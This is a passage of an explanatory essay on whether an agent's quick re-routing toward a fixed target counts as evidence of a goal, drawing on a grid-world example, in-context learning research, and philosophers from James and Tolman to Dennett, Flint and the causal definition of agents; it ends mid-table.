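# Whether rapid adaptation toward a fixed target is evidence of a goal

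## What it means to change route and keep the target

People explain and predict the behaviour of animals, other people and, increasingly, AI systems by attributing goals to them. One common reason for doing so is flexibility. When a system's usual route to an outcome fails and it soon reaches the same outcome by another route, an observer concludes that it was pursuing that outcome all along. This inference is controversial for AI systems that can learn during a test, because learning alone might explain the change of route.

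### The blocked corridor

A grid world is a simulated floor of square cells. Researchers like grid worlds because they can record every move and compute the best one. In this example, the grid is ten cells by ten, each cell is either open floor or wall, and one open cell is marked. The agent, the program being tested, moves one cell at a time and sees only the cells next to it. It receives a signal of 1 if it reaches the marked cell within thirty moves and 0 if it doesn't, then returns to its starting cell to try again. Three routes lead to the marked cell: a straight corridor, a longer northern route and an even longer southern route.

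On tries one to four, the agent reaches the target through the corridor. Before try five, the experimenter walls off a cell in the middle of the corridor. The agent fails on tries five and six, then reaches the target by the northern route on tries seven to ten. The experimenter records only whether the agent reached the target on each try and, if so, by which route.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. An episode is one full run of the task, which here includes all ten tries. After each episode, the experimenter clears the agent's memory of the run. Re-routing means reaching the same outcome by a different course of action, as the agent does on try seven.

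Walling off the corridor is a perturbation test, an experiment that changes the environment and checks which outcome the system still brings about. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on a language model that moved through grids drawn in text. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. They let the agent see the whole grid at every step, partly so that memory and exploration would not confound the results. The agent in the corridor sees very little at a time, so memory and exploration can still affect how it performs.

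It also matters which part of the world the experimenter changes. A new wall changes where the agent's moves lead, while relocating the mark would change which cell yields the signal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, separates these changes because a changed layout makes old evidence about actions unreliable, while a changed reward requires the agent to reinterpret its feedback.

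Psychologists tested animals with blocked paths long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s Edward Tolman trained 56 rats to reach a reward along a winding runway and then tested whether they would take a shortcut. He reasoned that a rat with a map of its surroundings should infer a new route when the familiar one is closed, while a rat that had learned only a chain of responses should fail. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of that experiment and its successors, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. Related tests remain popular. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 studies in which an animal had to go around a barrier to reach something it could see.

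### Four candidate systems

The simplest candidate is a system that follows one fixed route by replaying a stored sequence of moves. It would arrive on tries one to four and then walk into the new wall on every remaining try, so the record rules it out. Animals can come close to behaving this way. Kabadayi and colleagues describe an old experiment in which chickens that had used a detour some 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut that opened later.

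A system with a stored table of routes does better. Its table might list the corridor, then the northern way, then the southern way, with an instruction to move down one line after two failures. This system would produce the record exactly without working anything out during the test. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) points out that a ten-by-ten grid has $2^{100}$ possible arrangements of obstacles, too many for a complete table to be feasible. But a short table could still cover the few blockages that an experimenter is likely to try.

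The learner tries a route and uses the resulting signal to adjust its later choices, rather than working through such a list of fallbacks. If the learner is a neural network, training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and they stay fixed during the test. Those weights encode a learned update rule, a procedure for changing behaviour in response to feedback.

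The planner holds a map of which cells connect and searches it for a path to the marked cell. When it meets the new wall, it corrects the map and searches again. With a complete map, it could reach the marked cell on try five. If its map covers little beyond the corridor, it has to explore first and may well use up tries five and six doing so.

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, built almost this situation: a ten-by-ten maze with a hidden goal in a constant place and 25 successive layouts that obstructed the direct way. They ran 18 people, 9 rats and several kinds of simulated agent through it. Agents that relied on stored action values tended to hover in the same region and often failed when the new path led away from the goal. Agents that planned on a map generally chose better routes, but had to explore extensively once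 a new layout had made the map wrong. An intermediate design stores predictions of which places follow from which, without a full search for a path; it began with errors like those of the stored-value agents and was avoiding dead ends after a few trials. This intermediate agent also gave the best match to both the rats and the people. All these simulated agents kept updating what they had stored as the test went on, so they are not examples of learning with fixed weights. They do show that the line between learner and planner is blurrier than the four candidates suggest.

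Other work confirms that different mechanisms can pass a test with a blocked path. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, simulated animals that learned the layout of a maze and used it to plan their routes reproduced the behaviour of real rats in another of Tolman's detour tasks. Kabadayi and colleagues report a test in which robots without a map or internal representation of the goal's position had to turn away from the goal and pick one of four compartments, two of which led to it. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly, about as well as chickens. As the reviewers note, this shows only that the test can be passed without an internal representation, and leaves open how chickens pass it.

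### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A network can learn while its weights stay fixed, because other parts of the system can also carry information from one moment to the next.

A recurrent network has a memory made of activations, numbers that it recomputes at each step from the new input and from their own previous values. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $h_t$ for the memory at step $t$, $o_t$ for what the agent observes, $a_t$ for its action and $r_t$ for the signal that follows. Each step then takes two computations:

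$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

The function $f_\theta$ updates the memory with the latest action and its result, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ uses that memory to select the next action. The weights $\theta$ stay the same at every step, but the memory changes, so the same observation can lead to a different action later in the episode.

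Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained networks of this type on families of related tasks, emptied the memory at the start of each episode and then froze the weights. The networks went on adapting to new tasks within the episode. Without the reward among their inputs, they performed at chance on simple choice tasks, as one would expect if the feedback drives the adaptation. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, describe the arrangement as a "fast" learning algorithm that a "slow" one has stored in the weights; in small mazes their agent's average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps on the first run to 39.1 on the second. (They call each run an episode and the whole series of runs in one maze a trial. The series corresponds to an episode in the corridor case.)

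An update rule simple enough to work out by hand can reproduce the corridor record. The memory holds one score for each route, starting at 0.50 for the corridor, 0.40 for the northern route and 0.30 for the southern route. On each try, the agent takes the route with the highest score, then moves that score halfway towards the signal it received. The starting scores and the halfway step stand in for the weights and never change.

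| Try | Corridor | Way taken | Signal | Corridor score afterwards | Northern score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | corridor | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | open | corridor | 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | open | corridor | 1 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 4 | open | corridor | 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 5 | blocked | corridor | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 6 | blocked | corridor | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 7 | blocked | northern | 1 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
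| 8 | blocked | northern | 1 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

One failure lowers the corridor's score to 0.48, which is still higher than the northern route's score. A second failure lowers it below the northern route's score, and the agent switches to that route. If the experimenter then ends the episode and clears the memory, the scores return to their starting values and the agent runs into the wall again on its next try.

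A language model can do something similar with its input text, usually called its context. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the context starts empty, $C_0 = \emptyset$. After every step the system appends the agent's observation, action and reward, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole record. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines the simplest version, in which a fixed template turns each past attempt and its reward into text. In the corridor case, the context before the seventh try would contain four attempts through the corridor with reward 1 and two with reward 0. A model that has learned the right patterns in training can infer from this record that the corridor has stopped working.

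This kind of improvement, which happens within an episode and uses information in memory or input while the weights stay fixed, is in-context learning. Other methods, by contrast, continue training during use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) directly compares replaying earlier attempts in the context with training a small add-on set of weights on those attempts. Run and Ding count a prompt's effect as in-context learning only if the context contains evidence the model can use to change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task.

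Whether the agent's policy changes during the test depends on what counts as the policy. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) treats a learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to actions. That mapping is the same on the tenth try as on the first, and only the history fed into it has grown. It is equally correct to say that the agent's behaviour has changed, if behaviour means the route it takes from the starting cell. The dispute is partly about which description matters for having a goal.

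### The dispute

According to the confound argument, the agent received feedback between the block and the new route, and an update rule that favours whatever recently produced a signal is enough to explain the record. The learning is therefore a confound, a second factor mixed up with the one the experimenter wanted to test, so the record cannot show that the agent already had the marked cell as its goal when the test began.

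The opposing argument holds that a goal is simply a tendency to find another way to the same outcome when one way fails, and that learning from feedback is one way to do this. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) lends this some support, calling the capacity of goals to combine with knowledge of the world and guide behaviour flexibly "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". Behavioural approaches also lend it some support. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes them as attributing intentions wherever this helps to explain and predict behaviour, which is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

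### Same target, other means, quick change

Rapid adaptation toward a fixed target has three properties that can occur separately: the target stays the same, the means change, and they change quickly.

When the agent changes route, it is not obvious that its target stays the same, because several things could be the target. On every successful try, the agent reaches the marked cell, reaches a particular place in the grid, and gets a signal of 1. These always coincide in the corridor case, so the record fits constant pursuit of any of them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move the mark or change the signal, because a wall in the corridor leaves all three together.

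People talk of goals when a system reaches the same outcome by different means. An agent that moves at random takes a new route nearly every time but usually ends up somewhere else. The fixed-route system makes the same moves every time and reaches the same cell as long as the corridor is open.

Speed adds little evidence of a goal, partly because an agent can adapt quickly by chance. Suppose an agent picks one of the three routes at random on each try, and any open route leads to the target. With one route blocked, the probability of failing three times in a row is $(1/3)^3$, so the agent reaches the target within three tries of the block in 26 cases out of 27. It would be harder to explain by luck if the agent then kept taking the northern route, but that would be evidence from its persistence rather than its speed.

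Speed also depends on details of the update rule that have nothing to do with the target. The rule in the table weights recent tries heavily and abandons the corridor after two failures. A different rule could score the corridor by the plain average of all its signals so far. After four successes and $n$ failures, that score is $4/(4+n)$, which drops below the northern way's 0.40 only at the seventh failure, after the ten-try episode has ended. Both rules respond to the same signal and differ only in how quickly they discount old evidence. Run and Ding see this as a general difficulty for agents that adapt through context, since experience that was useful before a change can mislead them after it.

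How quickly a learner changes route also depends on its training. Wang and colleagues gave their networks choices between two options whose chances of paying out always summed to one. Each result was therefore informative about both options, and a rule learned on such tasks can exploit that link. Similarly, if the northern route had been open in every training grid with a blocked corridor, a single failure could be enough to send the learner north. A quick switch would then indicate how closely the test resembled the training.

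Slow adaptation is just as hard to interpret. A planner with an outdated map may need more tries than a table of routes, even though only the planner searches for a path to the marked cell. Researchers who study animal behaviour face a similar problem. Many of them treat getting around a barrier as a sign of insight or spatial reasoning only if the animal succeeds on its first attempt, rather than improving over repeated attempts. But Kabadayi and colleagues also discuss animals that improve abruptly after a single success, and one proposed explanation is that these animals had stopped being afraid of the unfamiliar enclosure.

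## The view that a goal is the flexible pursuit of one end

Since the nineteenth century, writers on the subject have treated reaching one end by varying the means as the defining sign of purpose. They had in mind frogs, cats, people and, later, machines. Several also counted learning as part of purpose, so they would take the agent's adjustment between tries five and seven in the corridor itself as evidence of a goal.

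### Fixed ends and fixed paths

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way. With the filings "the path is fixed", James writes, while with the lover "it is the end which is fixed". He draws the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it swims down and round the brim. He concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing means to reach them are the mark of mentality.

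Physiologists had already applied this test by altering the animal instead of its surroundings. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere machine would only swing the stump through the air, just as the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel. James notes that the frog sometimes does swing the stump. He also reports Goltz's finding that frogs without cerebral hemispheres often escape from under a glass bell by going down and round its rim.

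A headless frog that passes the test is a problem for anyone who treats the test as proof of a mind. James declines to say whether the physiologists' conclusions are right and cites them only for their underlying principle. He later points out that reflexes serve ends too. A person automatically shuts his eye when a cinder hits it and throws out his arms when he stumbles, while he runs for a departing train voluntarily. All three acts are appropriate, and an outside observer might be unable to tell which one is voluntary. Later behavioural accounts mostly dropped the inference to consciousness and kept the idea of a fixed end pursued by varying means.

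### Learning as the mark of purpose

Ralph Barton Perry, a student of James and later a teacher of Tolman at Harvard, wanted to know when an act occurs because of its result. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) he sums up many kinds of biological adjustment in one formula:

$$E + R = C.$$

Here $E$ is what the environment does, $R$ is the system's response and $C$ is the constant outcome. A house with a furnace and a thermostat fits the formula. The weather varies, the heating varies to match, and the indoor temperature stays the same. Perry accepts this as a genuine adjustment and says it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good. But he prefers to reserve the language of purpose for adjustments that are "plastic or modifiable". In an automatic adjustment like this one, anyone who knows the rule can deduce the response from the stimulus, so the result does not explain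 why the response occurs.

Learning can supply what is missing, because the earlier results of a learned act help to explain why it occurs now. Perry discussed this in *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918), using "docility" in its old sense of teachableness. The standard illustration is Edward Thorndike's experiment with a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside, which Tolman discusses in *Instinct and Purpose* (1920). The kitten squeezes, claws and bites at whatever it touches until one movement happens to open the door. Over repeated trials, it gradually learns that movement. By Tolman's account, Perry saw purpose chiefly in how the kitten selects this act and rejects the others.

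Tolman did not yet think that purpose required learning. He proposed that an inner condition such as hunger sets up a "determining adjustment", which makes a whole group of acts ready to occur. The acts vary, almost at random, until one leads to something that removes the condition. He counted this as purpose even if the animal never got any quicker. He found the same structure in a report of a bird that dropped twigs and pulled out part of its own nest but still ended up with a neat one.

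By 1932 Tolman had made learning part of his definition of purpose. Francis Irwin's review of *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, Tolman's book of that year, reports that Tolman defines purpose by persistence and docility, and that experiments can show both in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. A response is docile, in Tolman's sense, if its failure leads to trial and error and the animal then comes to select the attempts that reach the end more efficiently. Persistence alone would be a weaker criterion, since an animal can persist in a mistake. Clark Hull, Tolman's chief rival, observed in a 1936 address that organisms at an obstacle often repeat the same incorrect attempt, and that they also vary their reactions spontaneously.

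The corridor agent meets Tolman's later criterion. After the block, it repeats the old route twice, then tries another and keeps the one that works. According to the confound argument, the update rule produces this behavior. Tolman could accept that whole explanation, because he uses "docility" to mean selection by results.

Perry's remarks on automatism suggest a reply. The agent's frozen weights amount to a constant rule, and anyone who knew that rule and the full history of the episode could deduce the next action or its probability. By that standard the agent is as automatic as the thermostat, but a rat whose brain follows fixed laws of learning would be automatic too. Perry's contrast is useful only if the stimulus is what the agent meets on a single try. On tries five and seven the agent starts from the same cell with the same view, but it goes different ways because of the results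 of its earlier choices.

### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

During the Second World War, self-correcting machines gave this view new examples. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding text of cybernetics, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the system corrects its movement according to its remaining distance from the goal. A target-seeking torpedo behaves this way, but a clock does not, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands move towards no particular final state.

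Their account also explains a characteristic way of failing. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth. His hand overshoots, corrects too far and swings wider and wider until the water spills. They compare this to a machine with badly damped feedback. The patient's movements have a target even though he misses it, and the form of the error is evidence of what it was.

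Feedback is one mechanism, and several philosophers looked for a definition that would cover any mechanism. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), considers all the conditions in which a system would reach the goal and calls this set its variancy. For a system that starts in a given state, with $C$ as the set of possible surroundings and $G$ as the goal,

$$V_G = \{\, c \in C : \text{the system reaches } G \text{ under } c \,\}.$$

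The behaviour is plastic if $V_G$ has more than one member, and a larger set means greater plasticity.

In the corridor grid, for example, each of the three routes can be open or blocked, which makes $2^3 = 8$ layouts, and at least one route is open in seven of them. A system that replays the moves for the corridor reaches the target in the four layouts where the corridor is open. The agent that scores its routes reaches it in all seven layouts with an open route. If that agent starts with its initial scores and only the southern route is open, one failure lowers the corridor's score from 0.50 to 0.25, a second lowers the northern route's score from 0.40 to 0.20, and the agent then goes south. The system with a stored list of routes also reaches the target in all seven layouts, though it may need five tries.

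This measure counts outcomes and ignores mechanisms, so it does not distinguish the learner from the list. A wider set of conditions still can. Suppose that after try ten the experimenter reopens the corridor and blocks the other two routes. The list has instructions only for moving down, so the system ends at the southern route and stays there. The learner fails twice in the north and once in the south, which leaves the corridor with the highest score (0.242 against 0.241 for the northern route). It reaches the target again on the fourth try.

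Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), added a condition about what would have happened under different circumstances. He called a response and a circumstance "directively correlated" if they meet two conditions. Both must depend on some earlier event, and if that event had been different, within a certain range, the response would have changed with the circumstance so that the outcome stayed the same. One successful detour does not establish this, because the experimenter also needs to know that the agent would have taken a different route if the wall had been elsewhere. A causal definition of agents now uses a similar counterfactual.

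Most later discussion uses two terms from Ernest Nagel's *Teleology Revisited* (1977), plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if changes within it compensate for disturbances that are not too great. In the corridor, the northern route is evidence of plasticity, and the switch after the block is evidence of persistence. A system could have one without much of the other. For example, it might be able to reach the target from anywhere on the floor but be unable to recover from a new wall.

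### How observers recognise a goal

In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Fritz Heider asked how ordinary people distinguish what someone does intentionally from what merely happens. An impersonal cause tends to have different effects in different circumstances, whereas a person who wants something changes the means as circumstances change and produces the same effect. Heider called this equifinality. His claim is about how people explain behaviour, and infants are sensitive to much the same pattern.

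György Gergely and colleagues tested this in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995). They repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a barrier, jumped over it and stopped beside a larger circle. Babies look less at a display as they get used to it and look longer again when something violates their expectations. Once the infants were looking less, the researchers removed the barrier. In one new animation the small circle made the same jump although nothing was in the way, and in another it went straight to the large circle.

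The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen that movement many times and the straight path was new. A control group had watched the small circle make the same jump while the barrier stood off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no preference for either animation. The natural interpretation is that infants in the main group had taken the large circle as the small one's goal and expected the small one to take the most direct route available.

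The circles had no goals, because the researchers had drawn every movement. The experiment therefore supports a claim about when observers attribute goals, but it cannot show that those attributions are correct. The infants also expected the circles to reach their target efficiently, and plasticity does not include efficiency. If the experimenter reopened the corridor after try ten, the scoring agent would keep taking the longer northern route, because that route still earns a signal of 1 and its score keeps rising. An observer with the infants' expectation would find this odd. But the agent's signal is the same for short and long routes, so the detour is little evidence of whether the marked cell is its target.

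### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett turned this habit of observers into a theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981) he distinguishes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, one predicts it from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that the system works as intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at the set hour. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires. Dennett holds that if this last strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

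One worry is that the strategy works on anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which could be said to stand still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The explanation fits, but it predicts nothing that people could not predict without it. Dennett does accept saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at a certain temperature and turns on the boiler when it "believes" the room is too cold, though he admits that these beliefs are very thin. The same device, connected differently, could regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing about it is specific to heat.

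Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and more ways to act, such as ordering fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other environments, until it is hard to interpret its states as being about anything except the warmth of this room. He finds no point at which the thermostat changes from a mere gadget to a real believer, and he places people much further along the same scale.

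Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman never meant the beliefs and expectancies he attributed to rats as claims about real inner states. As late as 1959, Tolman called such notions "merely an aid to thinking", useful for predicting how behaviour would vary with the conditions. Dennett also relies on prediction, but he argues that the predictions succeed because they pick out an objective pattern.

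Dennett supports this with a story about Martians who know all of physics and can predict every human movement particle by particle. When a stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares in General Motors, they predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone and the vibration of his vocal cords. They do not see that countless other motions would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Dennett argues that the Martians would be missing something real, which is what these different sequences of movements have in common. The example fits James's description of a fixed end with varying means, and Dennett treats this pattern as a reason to believe that the end belongs in a correct description of the world.

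*Real Patterns* (1991) makes the idea more precise. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit, even if the short description contains a few errors. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules turn cells on and off at each step. Five cells can form a "glider", a shape that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict a region of the grid without computing every cell, and the prediction fails only when the glider runs into something.

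Listing the corridor record takes up to 600 bits, because it contains ten tries of up to thirty moves, each in one of four directions. "It goes to the marked cell by a route it believes is open" is far shorter and still gives an observer a lot of information, provided we add that the agent was slow to notice the wall. "It takes the route with the highest score" is also short, and together with the starting scores it predicts the two failures exactly. Both descriptions pick out real patterns by Dennett's standard, so the second does not count against the first. They would compete only in a new test where their predictions differed, and formal versions of the intentional stance become useful in such tests.

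### The digger wasp

*Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp, is Dennett's favourite example of apparent purpose that fails a perturbation test. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he uses an account by the science writer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out to pull it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in.

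Before the interference, the wasp seems to be checking the nest because she wants it to be safe. Afterwards, a better explanation seems to be a fixed routine in which a cricket at the edge triggers an inspection. The routine still has some flexibility, because the wasp finds the cricket wherever the experimenter has put it and brings it back. But she repeats the inspection even though it has already served its purpose.

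In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the popular version omits important evidence. Fabre also tested wasps from another colony, which took the cricket directly into the burrow after two or three displacements. Later observations were also mixed. By Tolman's criterion, the wasps that changed their behavior after a few repetitions were docile, unlike the wasp in the popular version.

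The popular story can still illustrate how a perturbation test would reveal a rigid routine, but it is poor evidence that *Sphex* wasps in general are rigid. It also shows that the result of such a test can depend on when the experimenter stops. If the corridor test had ended at try six, the agent would have looked as rigid as Fabre's most stubborn wasp.

### The marble, the missing mouse and the extra goal

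A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone knocks it, it comes back. It therefore shows both plasticity, which is reaching one end state from many starting points, and persistence, which is recovering from disturbances. If these are enough for a goal, the marble seems to have one, yet hardly anyone would say that it wants to be at the bottom.

Perry had already described the distinction that many defenders of the view rely on. A body that comes to rest tends *to* equilibrium, whereas an organism tends to *maintain* equilibrium, which requires an additional mechanism that varies its action to cancel disturbances. He compares a clock that runs down with a self-winding one. A candle flame also regains its shape after a gust of wind, but only because its original causes keep operating afterward, and the flame does nothing to offset the wind. The same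 is true of the marble. If someone glues a ridge across the side of the bowl, a slowly rolling marble will stop against it, just as James's filings stop at the card.

Nagel replies that in a goal-directed system, the disturbance and the compensating change must be able to vary independently, setting aside the mechanism that links them. For example, a room can be cold while its furnace is off. The marble fails this test because its position on the slope already fixes the force that pulls it back, so it can't be displaced without that correction. The corridor agent passes because on tries five and six it didn't change its route to compensate for the wall.

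Both replies exclude the marble but include the thermostat. Perry accepted calling the thermostat adapted and reserved "purpose" for something more. Another option is to stop looking for a boundary. Daniel McShea, in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), suggests that goal-directed things are guided by a larger structure around them, as a bacterium is when it swims up a food gradient. The bacterium can wander off course and still find the gradient wherever it ends up, which would account for both persistence and plasticity. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), J. G. Lee and McShea propose measuring these two properties in actual behaviour and treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

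If having a goal is a matter of degree, the marble is no longer a counterexample. It can score close to zero, since it recovers from a few kinds of disturbance by one kind of movement, while a bacterium scores higher and a person higher still. But the question "does it have a goal?" then no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Any score also depends on which disturbances the researchers try, as the corridor's eight layouts illustrate.

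Another objection is that the object sought may not exist. Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) describes a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. This is a serious problem for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who define purpose by a relation to another object, because there is no mouse for the cat's behaviour to be related to. It is less serious for a definition in terms of what would happen in other conditions, since the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. But someone seeking an elixir of eternal life would not find one under any conditions, so there is no counterfactual case for such a definition to use.

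Scheffler himself suggested explaining purposeful behavior by its past. An infant first cries from discomfort, and the crying brings its mother. After this has happened several times, the infant cries in order to bring her, even when she is out of the house. The earlier results of crying explain the present cry, so the explanation doesn't need an absent or future mother. This makes learning the source of purpose again, as it was for Perry and Tolman. If the mark and its signal were removed after try ten, the corridor agent would go on visiting the cell for a while because visits there used to produce the signal. On Scheffler's proposal, that history makes the cell its goal.

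Dennett has a more direct answer to the problem of the missing mouse. On his account, the cat believes there is a mouse in the hole and wants to catch it. We can therefore predict that the cat will stay by the hole, and the prediction works just as well if the belief is false. The attribution doesn't require a mouse because it describes how the cat treats the world. A critic may object that this assumes the beliefs and desires that the behavioural account was supposed to explain, but on Dennett's theory the attribution is true because it predicts successfully.

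The hardest objection for all these accounts, which Scheffler also raises, is that behaviour that fits one goal usually fits others. In the corridor, Braithwaite's variancy is identical for the mark, the place and the signal, because every layout that leads to one leads to the others. A larger variancy makes it more credible that the agent has *some* target but does not show which one.

The best reply is to vary other things. Dennett's improved thermostat gains a more definite goal as it gains more ways to sense and affect the room, because each one rules out interpretations that used to fit. Separating the mark from the signal in the corridor grid would rule out interpretations in much the same way, but from outside. Some ambiguity may survive every such test, as Dennett accepts in *Real Patterns*. Two interpreters could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same system, and each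 could predict it well while making different errors. There might be no further fact to decide between them. That is a problem for anyone who needs to know exactly what goal an agent has.

### Optimization without agents

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) restates the view for readers concerned with AI, using a definition that includes the marble. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. The definition does not mention beliefs, desires or learning, and it does not separate an agent from its environment. A ball in a valley and a growing tree both qualify. A computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly reducing the error in its estimate also qualifies, since it recovers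 if someone changes the estimate halfway through. A satellite in orbit does not, because after a push it stays in a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one.

Flint then describes how optimizing systems differ. Some are more robust than others, surviving larger disturbances or disturbances in more respects. In some, the part that optimizes is separate from the part it acts on, as builders are from a house, while in a tree the two are hard to tell apart. A small change, such as giving the builders a different plan, can redirect some systems to another target, but no comparably small change sends the ball to the top of the valley. These differences capture many of the distinctions that Perry and Nagel wanted from a definition of purpose, and the ball still counts as an optimizing system.

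In the corridor, the optimizing system would be the agent, its memory and the grid together, and the target configuration would be the agent on the marked cell. The record covers one starting cell and one new wall, a very small part of the possible basin. To find the basin's size, an experimenter would start the agent from other cells, build other walls and alter the scores in its memory partway through an episode. The agent could keep learning during all of these tests. If the scores recover and lead the agent back to the marked cell, the update rule is part of what makes the system robust. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses "wanting" in a similarly behavioural sense, for systems that keep finding ways round whatever obstacles they meet.

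## The causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt

Sommerhoff required that a system's response would have been different in different circumstances, but he did not specify which circumstances an experimenter should vary. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose varying the effects of the system's own actions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They wanted researchers to be able to test whether a system contains an agent and what that agent is trying to achieve, since researchers often assume the answers.

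Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Performance in the actual environment can't distinguish the rock from a purposeful system, because the rock already blocks the pipe perfectly. They offer their definition as an elaboration of, or an alternative to, the intentional stance and the cybernetic account of purpose.

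In its first four tries in the corridor, the agent might be like the rock, with a habit that happens to suit the grid. The new wall changes where the agent's moves lead, which is the kind of change the definition requires.

### Changes that a system can learn about

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly puts a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the outer squares. Each time, the mouse chooses a direction, ends up somewhere and either gets the cheese or doesn't. These events depend on standing facts about how slippery the floor is, how often the cheese is on each side and how the mouse chooses. Kenton and colleagues call the events object-level variables and the standing facts mechanism variables. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is its policy.

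An experimenter can change either kind of variable. If she moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse will go right and find nothing. This is a post-policy intervention, and it reveals little about whether the mouse would adapt, because the change came too late for the mouse to learn of it and revise its policy. In a pre-policy intervention, she changes how often the cheese is on the right and keeps it that way over many placements, so the mouse can find out and revise its policy.

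A wall that stood only during try five would be a post-policy intervention on the corridor agent. The agent would fail once, lower its corridor score to 0.48, and take the reopened corridor on try six. The wall in the original example stays up, so the agent has time to respond.

### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's example, the floor is icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

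$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left succeeds with the remaining probability of 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the same formula gives $0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$ for going right, and a mouse that knows about the change should switch to going left. The advantage of right over left simplifies to

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (2p-1)(2q-1),$$

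which changes sign whenever either $p$ or $q$ crosses one half.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
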